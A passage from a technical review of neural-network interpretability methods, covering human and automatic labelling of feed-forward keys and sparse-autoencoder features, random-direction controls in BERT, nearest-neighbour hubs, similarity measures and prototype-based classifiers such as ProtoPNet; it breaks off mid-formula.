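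Every sampled key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes showed at least one of the patterns found for their key. Because the 160 keys were chosen at random and all had a pattern, we can be 95% confident that more than 98% of the keys in the whole model have one. For any single layer, where only ten keys were sampled, the same confidence level gives a lower bound of 74%.

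Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in the first layer matched prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more patterns were semantic. A key in layer 13 matched prefixes that end partway through a range of times, such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 matched prefixes that were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

Geva and colleagues print the full annotation for one key in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in "press". The annotator also recorded a second pattern, "press/news related", in four prefixes, three of which end in "press". Three prefixes show neither pattern. The key seems to respond to the word rather than to a meaning, since its prefixes include both players who press a button and people who talk to the press. However, the annotator applied the second pattern unevenly, marking only three of the roughly ten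 prefixes that use "press" to mean journalism.

Three matches out of 25 is a low bar. Geva and colleagues chose it because they reasoned that three random sentences would be unlikely to share a pattern. This is true of a specific word. If one prefix in a thousand ends in that word, the chance that at least three of 25 random prefixes do is about two in a million. Broad topics would recur by chance much more often. If every prefix belonged to one of 20 equally common topics, such as sport or military history, 98% of random sets of 25 would contain a topic with at least three prefixes. The average set would contain about 2.5 such topics, not far below the 3.6 patterns that the annotators found, but those topics would cover only about a third of the prefixes. The coverage of 65% to 80% is therefore better evidence for the semantic patterns than the fact that every key had one. Geva and colleagues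 did not repeat the reading with random vectors, a control that researchers have since applied to the language model BERT.

One test of the split between shallow and semantic layers did not rely on annotators. For each of 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, researchers took the 50 best-matching prefixes, removed the first word, the last word or a random word from each, and measured how much the match with the key changed. Removing the last word generally had a larger effect than removing the first, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This is expected if lower keys respond to particular final words and upper keys to the wider context. It doesn't show that the wider context amounts to a topic people would recognise, because a key that responded to an arbitrary mixture of earlier words would give the same result.

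As described earlier, a value's top word matched the word after its key's best prefix in at most 3.5% of cases. Geva and colleagues also examined the most promising 100 of the 65,536 values, those that put the highest probability on a single word. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word followed at least one of the key's 50 best prefixes. How often it did so varied widely. One value in layer 15 promotes "part", which follows 92% of its key's prefixes, while another value promotes "jail", which follows only 4%, or two of the 50.

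### 200 features from Gemma 2

Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders find more readable units than the feed-forward layer already contains. They took layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, near the middle of the model, and drew 50 features at random from each of four sources:

- the layer's own 9,216 keys
- a top-k version of the same keys, which keeps only the ten strongest activations for each word and sets the rest to zero
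- a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output
- a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the layer while using only a few of its features at a time

One of the authors labelled each feature after seeing the ten texts that activated it most in a web collection of 200 million tokens. The features came in random order with their sources hidden. The author called a feature superficial if it responded to something like a particular word or punctuation mark, conceptual if it responded to a broader idea, and uninterpretable if there was no clear pattern.

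| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Share with a clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward keys | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% |
| Top-k keys | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% |

One key responded to the word "now" and another to coasts. A transcoder feature responded to college degrees.

The keys and the sparse autoencoder look equally readable, but samples of 50 are too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the keys runs from about 17% to 42%, and the sparse autoencoder could be anywhere from 16 percentage points worse than the keys to 20 points better. The transcoder's lead over the keys is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that lead comes from superficial features, which suggests that the transcoder is better at isolating single words than ideas.

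The annotation was not fully blind. In a separate task, an annotator guessed the source of each feature and was right for 86% of the plain keys, where chance would be about 25%. The annotator recognised them by the size and spread of their activations, not by the content of the texts. An author who recognised the keys could have judged them more kindly or more harshly. But the annotator recognised only 28% of the top-k keys, and those did slightly better than the plain ones, so favouritism towards the keys probably doesn't explain the result.

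Ye and colleagues also compared the keys' value vectors with the corresponding vectors of the transcoder. Only 527 keys, or 5.7%, had a near-identical counterpart (a cosine above 0.9), while 41% had nothing similar (below 0.3). In samples of 50, 23 of the features with a counterpart had a clear pattern, compared with 9 of the keys without one. Keys that a separately trained network also learns are therefore more likely to be readable, though most of those sampled had no clear pattern.

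*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, neurons were significantly less interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features, based on random samples of 100 of each. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The comparison also differed from the one in Gemma because its sparse autoencoder read the running vector to which all earlier layers contribute, whereas Gemma's read the output of a single feed-forward layer. The equal scores in Gemma may not carry over to other models, or to sparse autoencoders trained elsewhere in the network.

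### Automatic descriptions and the untrained model

People can label a few hundred features at most, so Ye and colleagues also used an automatic test. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. As a baseline, Ye and colleagues ran the test on the feed-forward keys of an untrained model with random parameters.

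| Source | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward keys | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Top-k keys | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | not tested |
| Keys of a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

In Gemma, the keys score 0.710, only 0.031 more than in an untrained network.

Part of the explanation is that most of the 14 texts are usually negative examples. *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark that supplies the test, uses ten random texts, two that activate the feature most strongly and two drawn with a probability proportional to their activation. If only the last four activate the feature, a judge who always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.714, which is more than the trained keys achieved. (Ye and colleagues describe the test as having exactly two activating texts, in which case the same judge would score 0.857.)

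The true floor for the keys is probably lower, because random texts can also count as activating. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark counts a text as activating if the feature's activation on any word exceeds 1% of its maximum. Feed-forward keys tend to respond weakly to many texts, so a judge with a good description, such as "coasts", would lose points for every unrelated text that crosses the threshold.

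The top-k scores support this explanation. The top-k version uses the same keys and values as the plain one but ignores weak activations, and this alone closes about 85% of the gap to the sparse autoencoder in both models. Most of the sparse autoencoder's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from activating less often rather than from better directions. Ye and colleagues give no top-k score for the random model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would appear without training.

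Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, investigated why untrained networks do so well. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In many settings, descriptions of the features scored about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector. A randomised network normally gives every occurrence of "now" the same starting vector, so some of its features will respond to "now", and a description that says so is correct. Features of the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few words. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the randomised ones.

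This also matters for the shallow patterns in the Wikipedia model. A first-layer key that matches prefixes ending in "substitutes" is easy to read, but an untrained layer might contain similar keys. The television key in layer 16 is harder to explain without training. Heap and colleagues studied sparse-autoencoder features rather than keys, so someone would have to label keys from an untrained model to be sure. Ye and colleagues used their random model only in the automatic tests, so their human labels have no untrained baseline either.

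Scores for individual features are also much less reliable than averages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When the example texts were redrawn at random, on a test similar to the one above, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in the next. Average scores were steadier, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text in the smaller model. The average over a random sample of entries can therefore be informative even when each entry's score is mostly noise.

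### How both results can be true

The two human studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Geva and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 layers, trained on Wikipedia | Gemma-2-2B |
| Keys sampled | 160, from all layers | 50, from layer 13 |
| Examples per key | 25 sentence prefixes | 10 longer texts |
| Pool | the model's training data | web text |
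| Criterion | a pattern in at least 3 examples | a clear pattern overall |
| Annotators | graduate students, one per key | one author |
| Keys with a pattern | 100% | 28% |

The criterion probably matters most. The typical key in the Wikipedia model had between three and four patterns, which together covered 16 to 20 of its 25 prefixes. If the patterns didn't overlap, each covered about five. Someone asked to list recurring patterns would find some in such a key, but someone asked whether the key has a clear pattern could reasonably answer no. The "press" key would pass either test. A key with five prefixes about ships, five about elections, five ending in "of" and ten with nothing in common would pass only the first.

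A short list of examples makes this worse. If a pattern appears in a fifth of a key's best matches, spread evenly through the ranking, the chance that at least three of the top ten show it is only about 32%. A reader could easily miss such a pattern in a list of ten but notice it in a list of 25. The form of the examples probably matters too, because a prefix stops at the word where the key matched, which makes a shared last word hard to miss, whereas a longer text contains many other things that might be relevant.

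The pools may also have contributed. Wikipedia has many formulaic sentences, and near-copies can create a pattern by themselves. The list for the "press" key includes "She decides not to press" twice, differing only in capitalization. Gemma's training data was presumably much more varied, and the web texts used to read its keys did not come from a known training set.

Gemma's layers also differ from the Wikipedia model's in that they multiply each key's match by a second factor, or gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a gated neuron effectively detects one direction when its activation is strongly positive and a different, nearly perpendicular one when it is strongly negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two features. Someone who reads a neuron's positive and negative activations together could see two unrelated themes, even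 where each sign alone has one.

A third criterion suggests that the wording of the question can change the result substantially. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asks people only to spot which one of five texts does not activate a feature, without naming a pattern or deciding whether it is clear. For texts from the top tenth of each feature's activations, people were right 78% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they did not recognise the theme, they recognised it in about 72% of the trials. Ye and colleagues' annotator found a clear pattern in only 30% of sparse-autoencoder features. The two studies used different features and texts, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to those differences alone.

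### What a random sample leaves open

Random sampling stops researchers from choosing which entries to label, but the labels still depend on the annotator's judgement. In both studies, one person labelled each key, so readers cannot tell how often a second person would have agreed. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reduced the influence of any one person's standards by dividing 150 randomly sampled features from one model among five raters, but each feature still had only one rater. The raters did not know which method had produced each feature. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a feature is interpretable.

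Both studies also labelled only the strongest matches. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the examples were top activations, but noticeably harder when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Sampling more keys at random would not reveal this difference, because the bias comes from how the texts are chosen.

A simple random sample also gives every entry the same weight, however much the network uses it, which can be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, only 5.9% of transcoder features closely matched a single neuron, but those features accounted for 57.9% of all activations. A random sample of 50 features would contain about three of them. Estimating how much of the network's activity is readable would require drawing features in proportion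 to how often they are active.

Even a complete set of correct labels might not explain the output, because a layer's top word in the Wikipedia model usually isn't the top word of any single entry. Geva and colleagues found that when at least one entry did have the same top word as the layer, the word was a very common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Single entries seem to determine easy predictions, while harder ones seem to come from many entries combined.

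To study a particular behaviour, it can be more useful to select entries by their effect than at random. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's preference for the correct verb form. The model has several hundred thousand neurons, so a random sample of 50 would probably include none of those 200. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that link the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

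## Controls: random directions, other datasets and weaker matches

Sampling learned entries at random shows how often they have coherent neighbours, but not how often a meaningless vector would. If random vectors did as well, a coherent list would show that the encoder places similar inputs close together, not that the entry stands for anything. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave annotators lists for random vectors, and they found patterns in these about as often as in the real lists.

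### Random directions in BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It places a marker in front of every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's final vector, which has 768 numbers, to represent the sentence as a whole. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset
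- 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The researchers call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron. A neuron's top sentences are those with the highest value in that coordinate. Ranking sentences by one coordinate is the same as ranking them by their dot product with a vector that has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Each neuron is therefore a direction, and they could read random directions in the same way.

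Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, all from one corpus, and looked for a property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it contained top matches or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top matches for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
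| Top matches for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions. On average, 6.8 of the ten sentences showed the pattern for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random draws that had a pattern.

Annotators seldom found patterns in random draws, which shows that they were not simply imagining the patterns in the top matches. But a coherent list hardly helps to tell a neuron from a random direction, because 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions produced one. If a vector was equally likely to be either beforehand, the probability that it is a neuron given a coherent list is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.82), or 49%.

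With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 18 percentage points in favour of neurons to 23 in favour of random directions. The annotators also differed a lot, with one finding 23 patterns in 40 directions and another finding 40 in 25.

BERT's neurons are also less promising units than a transformer's feed-forward keys, because no function such as ReLU acts separately on each coordinate of BERT's final vector. The same control could give a different result for feed-forward keys.

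### One neuron, three meanings

The second control keeps the vector and changes the retrieval pool. In the Quora questions, the top matches for neuron 221 are about what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. In the question-answering passages, they are sentences that open with a date, including one about plans for a new football stadium and one about the Battle of Britain. In the novels, they describe characters taking things, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of pockets and bags.

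Any of these lists would look convincing on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging patterns with the same meaning.

The three lists could still share something less obvious. For example, all nine sentences that the paper prints for this neuron contain proper names. Names are too common in all four corpora to explain why these sentences ranked highest, but a reader could test whether they matter by replacing them with pronouns and measuring the neuron again. A reader who saw only the questions about songs probably wouldn't think of this test.

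### Why almost any direction has coherent matches

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the corpora. Using only a sentence's BERT vector, a linear classifier identified with high accuracy which of the four corpora the sentence came from. The corpora therefore occupy different regions of the space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each corpus.

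The other part of the explanation is that similar sentences have nearby vectors. The far end of a corpus in any direction contains few sentences, and these often lie close together, so they tend to be alike.

A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that the questions in one corpus form a cluster about songs around (5, 1) and another about mathematics around (1, 3). A second corpus has a cluster about battles around (−1, 5) and one about football around (2, −2). The dot products with three directions are:

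| Direction | Songs | Mathematics | Battles | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The first direction seems to mean songs in one corpus and battles in the other. The second seems to mean songs in the first corpus and football in the second, and the third seems to mean mathematics in the first and battles in the second. Every direction returns a clear topic from each corpus, even though I could have picked the directions without looking at the clusters.

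To test the role of closeness, the researchers compared the dot products among a direction's top ten sentences with those between each top sentence and its ten closest sentences in the whole corpus. The two sets of values overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, where 1 is complete overlap) than when they had not (0.010). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but both overlaps are small, so the result only modestly supports the paper's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters.

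### What this means for memory entries

The MemDPC gallery has the same weakness, because a random vector would probably have three similar-looking neighbours too. Ruling this out would require adding rows for random vectors of the same length as the entries, and rows from another video collection.

The illusion may not carry over to an entry that sits inside a cluster of inputs instead of marking a direction. The keys in the memory of Kaiser and colleagues are running averages of real feature vectors, and the training loss of Park and colleagues pulls feature vectors towards their nearest entry. Such entries should lie unusually close to their neighbours. In a 256-dimensional space, the cosine between a random vector and a given input is typically within about 0.06 of zero, and the highest cosine among 10,000 unrelated inputs would be only about 0.24. Chance therefore does not explain a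 cosine of 0.9 between an entry and its nearest neighbours.

Changing the pool also affects such an entry differently, because its scores should fall sharply if nothing in the new pool matches. Scores were less helpful in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten values for the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped 38% of the time, so a neuron's apparent meaning could change without a clear drop in score.

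Even a very close match doesn't show that the entry's position is special, because a randomly chosen photograph's neighbours are usually similar to it too. A fair control for an entry inside a cluster is therefore a random input from the pool. If the entry's neighbours are no more alike than that input's neighbours, training has put the entry among the data, but not necessarily anywhere more meaningful than a typical data point.

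### Random controls in newer language models

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review research on how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They point out that random controls randomise different parts, which affects what the results mean. Most recent controls involve sparse autoencoders, whose features each have a key and a value, much like entries in a key-value memory.

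Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the keys and values separately in autoencoders for the middle of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the values had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, while the keys could change freely. In another, the keys stayed random, and training adjusted only the values and the activation thresholds. They scored 200 randomly chosen features from each version with an automatic test like Ye and colleagues'. Each feature's description was based on up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. Half of the 100 test texts activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5.

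With one type of autoencoder, ordinary features scored 0.90 on average and those with nearly random values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This is a fair criticism of the test, but "nearly random" allows a good deal of learning. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a value turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so as much as 36% of its squared length can be new.

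The version with random keys is the closest to the BERT experiment, because the keys determine which texts activate a feature. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so learned keys seem to be much easier to describe than random ones in this model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the BERT result, because the BERT annotators saw only the ten strongest matches, while the Gemma test also included texts that activated the feature weakly. A random direction's ten strongest matches can be similar even when its weaker ones have no consistent theme.

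Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They used Pythia models from before training and also made versions with new random parameters that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several standard measures, these versions resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained models did. An untrained network can therefore be too easy a control if training changes the overall size of its parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, descriptions scored clearly worse for the randomised versions than for the trained one, but the gap narrowed in larger models.

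Random networks may do so well because they preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose an input vector x is the sum of a few vectors from a long fixed list, such as one for each word or topic. Then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the vectors on the list and z is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces WDz, which is still a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, now the columns of WD. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random layers with ReLU may even strengthen this structure, but they leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in real models.

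They also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p_t log₂ p_t, where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "now" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. This measure is the basis for the earlier finding that features become less tied to single words in later layers only in trained models. High entropy alone does not show that a feature comes from training, because entropy was also high in the control with a fresh random vector for every word, where descriptions failed to predict activations. A feature that has both high entropy and a description that predicts its activations well is harder to explain without training.

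Random controls separate trained from untrained models most clearly when researchers know what the features should contain. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) with transformers trained on records of chess games. The researchers could reconstruct the board position from a trained model's autoencoder features with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialised model. The first layer's score was misleading, however, because it mostly reflected pieces that hadn't moved. It was 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares, but 0.01 when the test excluded them.

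### Looking below the top matches

You can't tell from a top-ten list whether a direction tracks a property throughout a corpus or only has a cluster at its end. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by dividing each corpus into fifths according to a neuron's value and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. If a neuron tracks a word, the count should rise or fall steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. Five counts would do this by chance 1.7% of the time, because only 2 of their 120 possible orders rise or fall throughout.

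Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four corpora. That is about 25 times the share expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated, so some directions in BERT have a meaning that holds across corpora. However, the tokens that most often followed steady trends were mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which a reader of top-ten lists would hardly notice.

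The third control therefore samples matches from the whole range. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing the examples used to describe more than 500 sparse-autoencoder features. Each description came from 40 short excerpts, chosen as the strongest matches, at random from all activating excerpts, or evenly across the range of activation. Of the 200 test excerpts, 100 activated the feature, with ten from each tenth of the range.

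Descriptions based on the strongest matches were specific and seldom fit excerpts that did not activate the feature. However, they missed many weaker activations and did worse on average than descriptions based on the other two selections. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing on top matches alone would have hidden this trade-off, because the narrow descriptions fit those matches well.

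The result also depends on which non-activating examples the test includes. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature activates on fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant contexts. Suppose a description fits 90% of the texts that activate a feature and 5% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would classify 92.5% of the texts correctly. In a real corpus where one text in 10,000 activates the feature, only about one in 560 of the texts that fit the description would activate it. A description such as "sentences about music" could pass the balanced test even if the feature responded only to song titles in quotation marks.

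Near misses can expose such errors because they resemble the activating examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 activating texts from four bands of activation strength, ten texts with no activation and ten near misses. It also scores each feature with a description written for a different feature, which shows how well an irrelevant description would do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder examples from texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. It uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, so near-copies of the same passage can't inflate the score.

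Comparing similar entries side by side can also reveal that the boundary between them is arbitrary. In *DECODE* (2026), one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another responded only to "state". Each had a reasonable description, but a participant who saw both noticed that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which neither list would have shown alone.

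Weak matches can also make a test too easy. In two-choice tests like the one by Borowski and colleagues, participants see the images that activate a feature least as well as those that activate it most. If the least activating images all show corn, a participant can rule out a new picture of corn without understanding what the feature responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If participants still choose correctly more than half the time, they must be using the weakly activating images.

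### Inputs that appear in too many lists

Some inputs are among the nearest neighbours of very many vectors. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call them hubs. They define N_k(x) as the number of other points in a dataset that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, but its distribution becomes more skewed as the number of dimensions grows, so that a few points appear in a great many neighbour lists and many appear in almost none.

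The researchers measured this lopsidedness using skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution. For 10,000 random points with uniformly distributed coordinates and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates, the skewness was 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

In high dimensions, hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is slightly closer to everything else. With 100 normally distributed coordinates, a typical point lies about 10 units from the centre and about 14.1 from another point. A point only 8.6 units from the centre is about 13.1 from the others on average. Distances from a given point usually vary by less than one unit around their average, so being one unit closer is enough to put the central point in many nearest-neighbour lists.

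Real data show the same effect, though less strongly than their number of dimensions would suggest. Across 50 real datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. Real data also tend to form clusters, with hubs near the centre of each. Cosine similarity removed the hubs from the normally distributed data but not from most of the real datasets that Radovanović and colleagues tested with it. The largest skewness in their table, 8.8, is for a collection of film reviews that they compared by cosine.

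BERT's most frequently retrieved sentences are of a different kind. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, although the average question appeared only about 0.05 times. The 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. These are outliers, whereas the hubs that Radovanović and colleagues describe are central. The difference follows from the similarity measure:

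‖m − x‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(m · x)

If m is unrelated to the inputs, m · x is usually small, so Euclidean distance tends to favour inputs with small ‖x‖. The dot product leaves out ‖x‖² and favours inputs far out in the direction of m.

In both cases, entries with nothing in common can have overlapping lists. But hubs don't explain the whole BERT illusion, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

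Hubs in a memory bank are easy to find by counting how often each input appears in the neighbour lists of all entries. If 1,024 entries each have three neighbours in a pool of 10,000 videos, the average video appears about 0.3 times. A video that appears 40 times is little help in interpreting any one of those entries. The counts also show which videos never appear, and so how much of the pool the entries don't cover.

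### Which similarity measure reflects the model

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested similarity measures for a related purpose, which was to explain a classifier's prediction by showing the most similar training example. They used six datasets of images, texts and tables, and ran three tests:

- **Randomised model.** They ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, first with the trained model and then with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure doesn't depend on what the model has learned.
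- **Same class.** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test input.
- **Same subclass.** They merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell these apart. The example most similar to a cat should still be a cat, not just another member of the same large class.

| Measure | Passed the randomised-model test | Same class | Same subclass |
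|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between raw inputs | no | 67% | 62% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | no | 58% | 28% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | no | 87% | 74% |
| Cosine between gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75% |

The dot product did badly because long vectors can rank first for very different inputs. The last hidden layer improved on raw inputs mainly in the same-class test, and in the same-subclass test its cosine did hardly better. Neighbours in the last layer therefore seem to depend much more on the distinctions that training rewarded than on finer resemblances. If an entry's neighbours in that layer all belong to one class, giving the entry a more specific label would be risky.

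Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure in the table, which compares the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on each example. But this measure uses the examples' classes, which gives it an advantage in the same-class test. It also can't be applied directly to a memory entry, because an entry has no class and no error to reduce.

Despite these results, the dot product can still be useful. If a network uses the dot product to compute how strongly an entry is activated, a long vector does activate it strongly, and a list ranked by cosine would leave out this effect. If a theme disappears when cosine replaces the dot product, the theme may have come from the length of the vectors.

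### The controls to report

A sound reading would report the following controls next to its gallery or labels.

| Control | What to do | Result that would weaken the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Mix lists for random vectors and random real inputs with the real lists, and hide which is which | Annotators find as many patterns in them |
| Randomised encoder | Train the memory again on top of an encoder with random parameters of similar size | The entries have equally good labels |
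| Second pool | Search a different collection and print the scores | A new theme appears at similar scores |
| Weaker matches | Test the label on unseen examples from the whole range, including near misses | The label fits only the top matches, or also fits the near misses |
| Hub count | Count how often each input appears across all entries | A few inputs fill many of the lists |
| Second measure | Repeat the search with cosine or another measure | The theme disappears |

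A study also needs enough random vectors to detect a difference from learned entries. If 80% of learned entries and 50% of random vectors have coherent neighbours, it needs about 36 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If 70% of random vectors have coherent neighbours, it needs about 290 of each. The BERT study, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, could have detected only a large difference.

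Random vectors, hub counts and a second measure take little extra computation because they reuse the feature vectors from the original search. The randomised encoder needs the most computation of the controls because it requires training the memory again.

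## Networks that decide by comparison with prototypes or stored cases

All the readings so far take place after training, and they can mislead when the network's use of an entry does not depend on resemblance, as in MemDPC.

Other networks compute their answer from how similar the input is to a set of prototypes or stored examples. Researchers call this case-based reasoning because people can trace the answer to similar earlier cases.

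### Prototypes decoded into images

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) attached a prototype classifier to an autoencoder and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into 40 numbers, and the classifier computes the squared distance from these to each of 15 prototypes. It then multiplies the distances by learned weights to get a score for each digit. Because each prototype also consists of 40 numbers, the decoder can turn it into an image.

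Training minimises the classification error and the reconstruction error, plus two terms that keep the prototypes readable:

- R₁ is the squared distance from a prototype to the closest training example, averaged over the prototypes.
- R₂ is the squared distance from a training example to the closest prototype, averaged over the examples.

The researchers tested these terms on a network that sorted computer-generated pictures of cars by viewing angle. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images when R₁ was removed, and some were nearly the same when R₂ was removed. R₁ also reduces a problem with the decoded entries of anomaly detectors, which is that the decoder may receive a vector unlike any it was trained on.

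The network with prototypes was almost as accurate as an ordinary network of similar complexity. It classified 99.22% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for the ordinary network. On the car images, the scores were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one test image out of 154.

Li and colleagues print all 15 digit prototypes with their weights, not just a selection. For 14 of them, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the picture resembles. The remaining prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. The researchers point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if two of its ends met. Someone who saw only the picture would label it "2" and miss its larger effect on 7 and 8.

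The negative weights also mean that the network decides largely by elimination. One prototype looks like an 8 and has a weight of −20.45 for that digit. A squared distance of 1 from this prototype lowers an image's score for 8 by 20.45, while a squared distance of 0.1 lowers it by only about 2. The network therefore classifies a handwritten 6 as a 6 mainly because the image is far from the prototypes of other digits, and its resemblance to a prototype 6 is only part of the calculation.

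The decoded cars all have the same average colour. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned to ignore colour when judging the angle. R₂ could also produce this by pulling each prototype towards the middle of a group of differently coloured cars. Either way, a decoded prototype can leave out details that vary within its group, which a photograph of one car cannot do.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

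Decoders of this kind did not produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore dropped the decoder and tied each prototype to a patch of a real training image. They tested the resulting network, ProtoPNet, mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

The encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the 49 vectors represents one patch of the photograph, although the surrounding area influences it too. A prototype p has the same number of coordinates as one of these vectors. Its similarity to the photograph is

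g(p) = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

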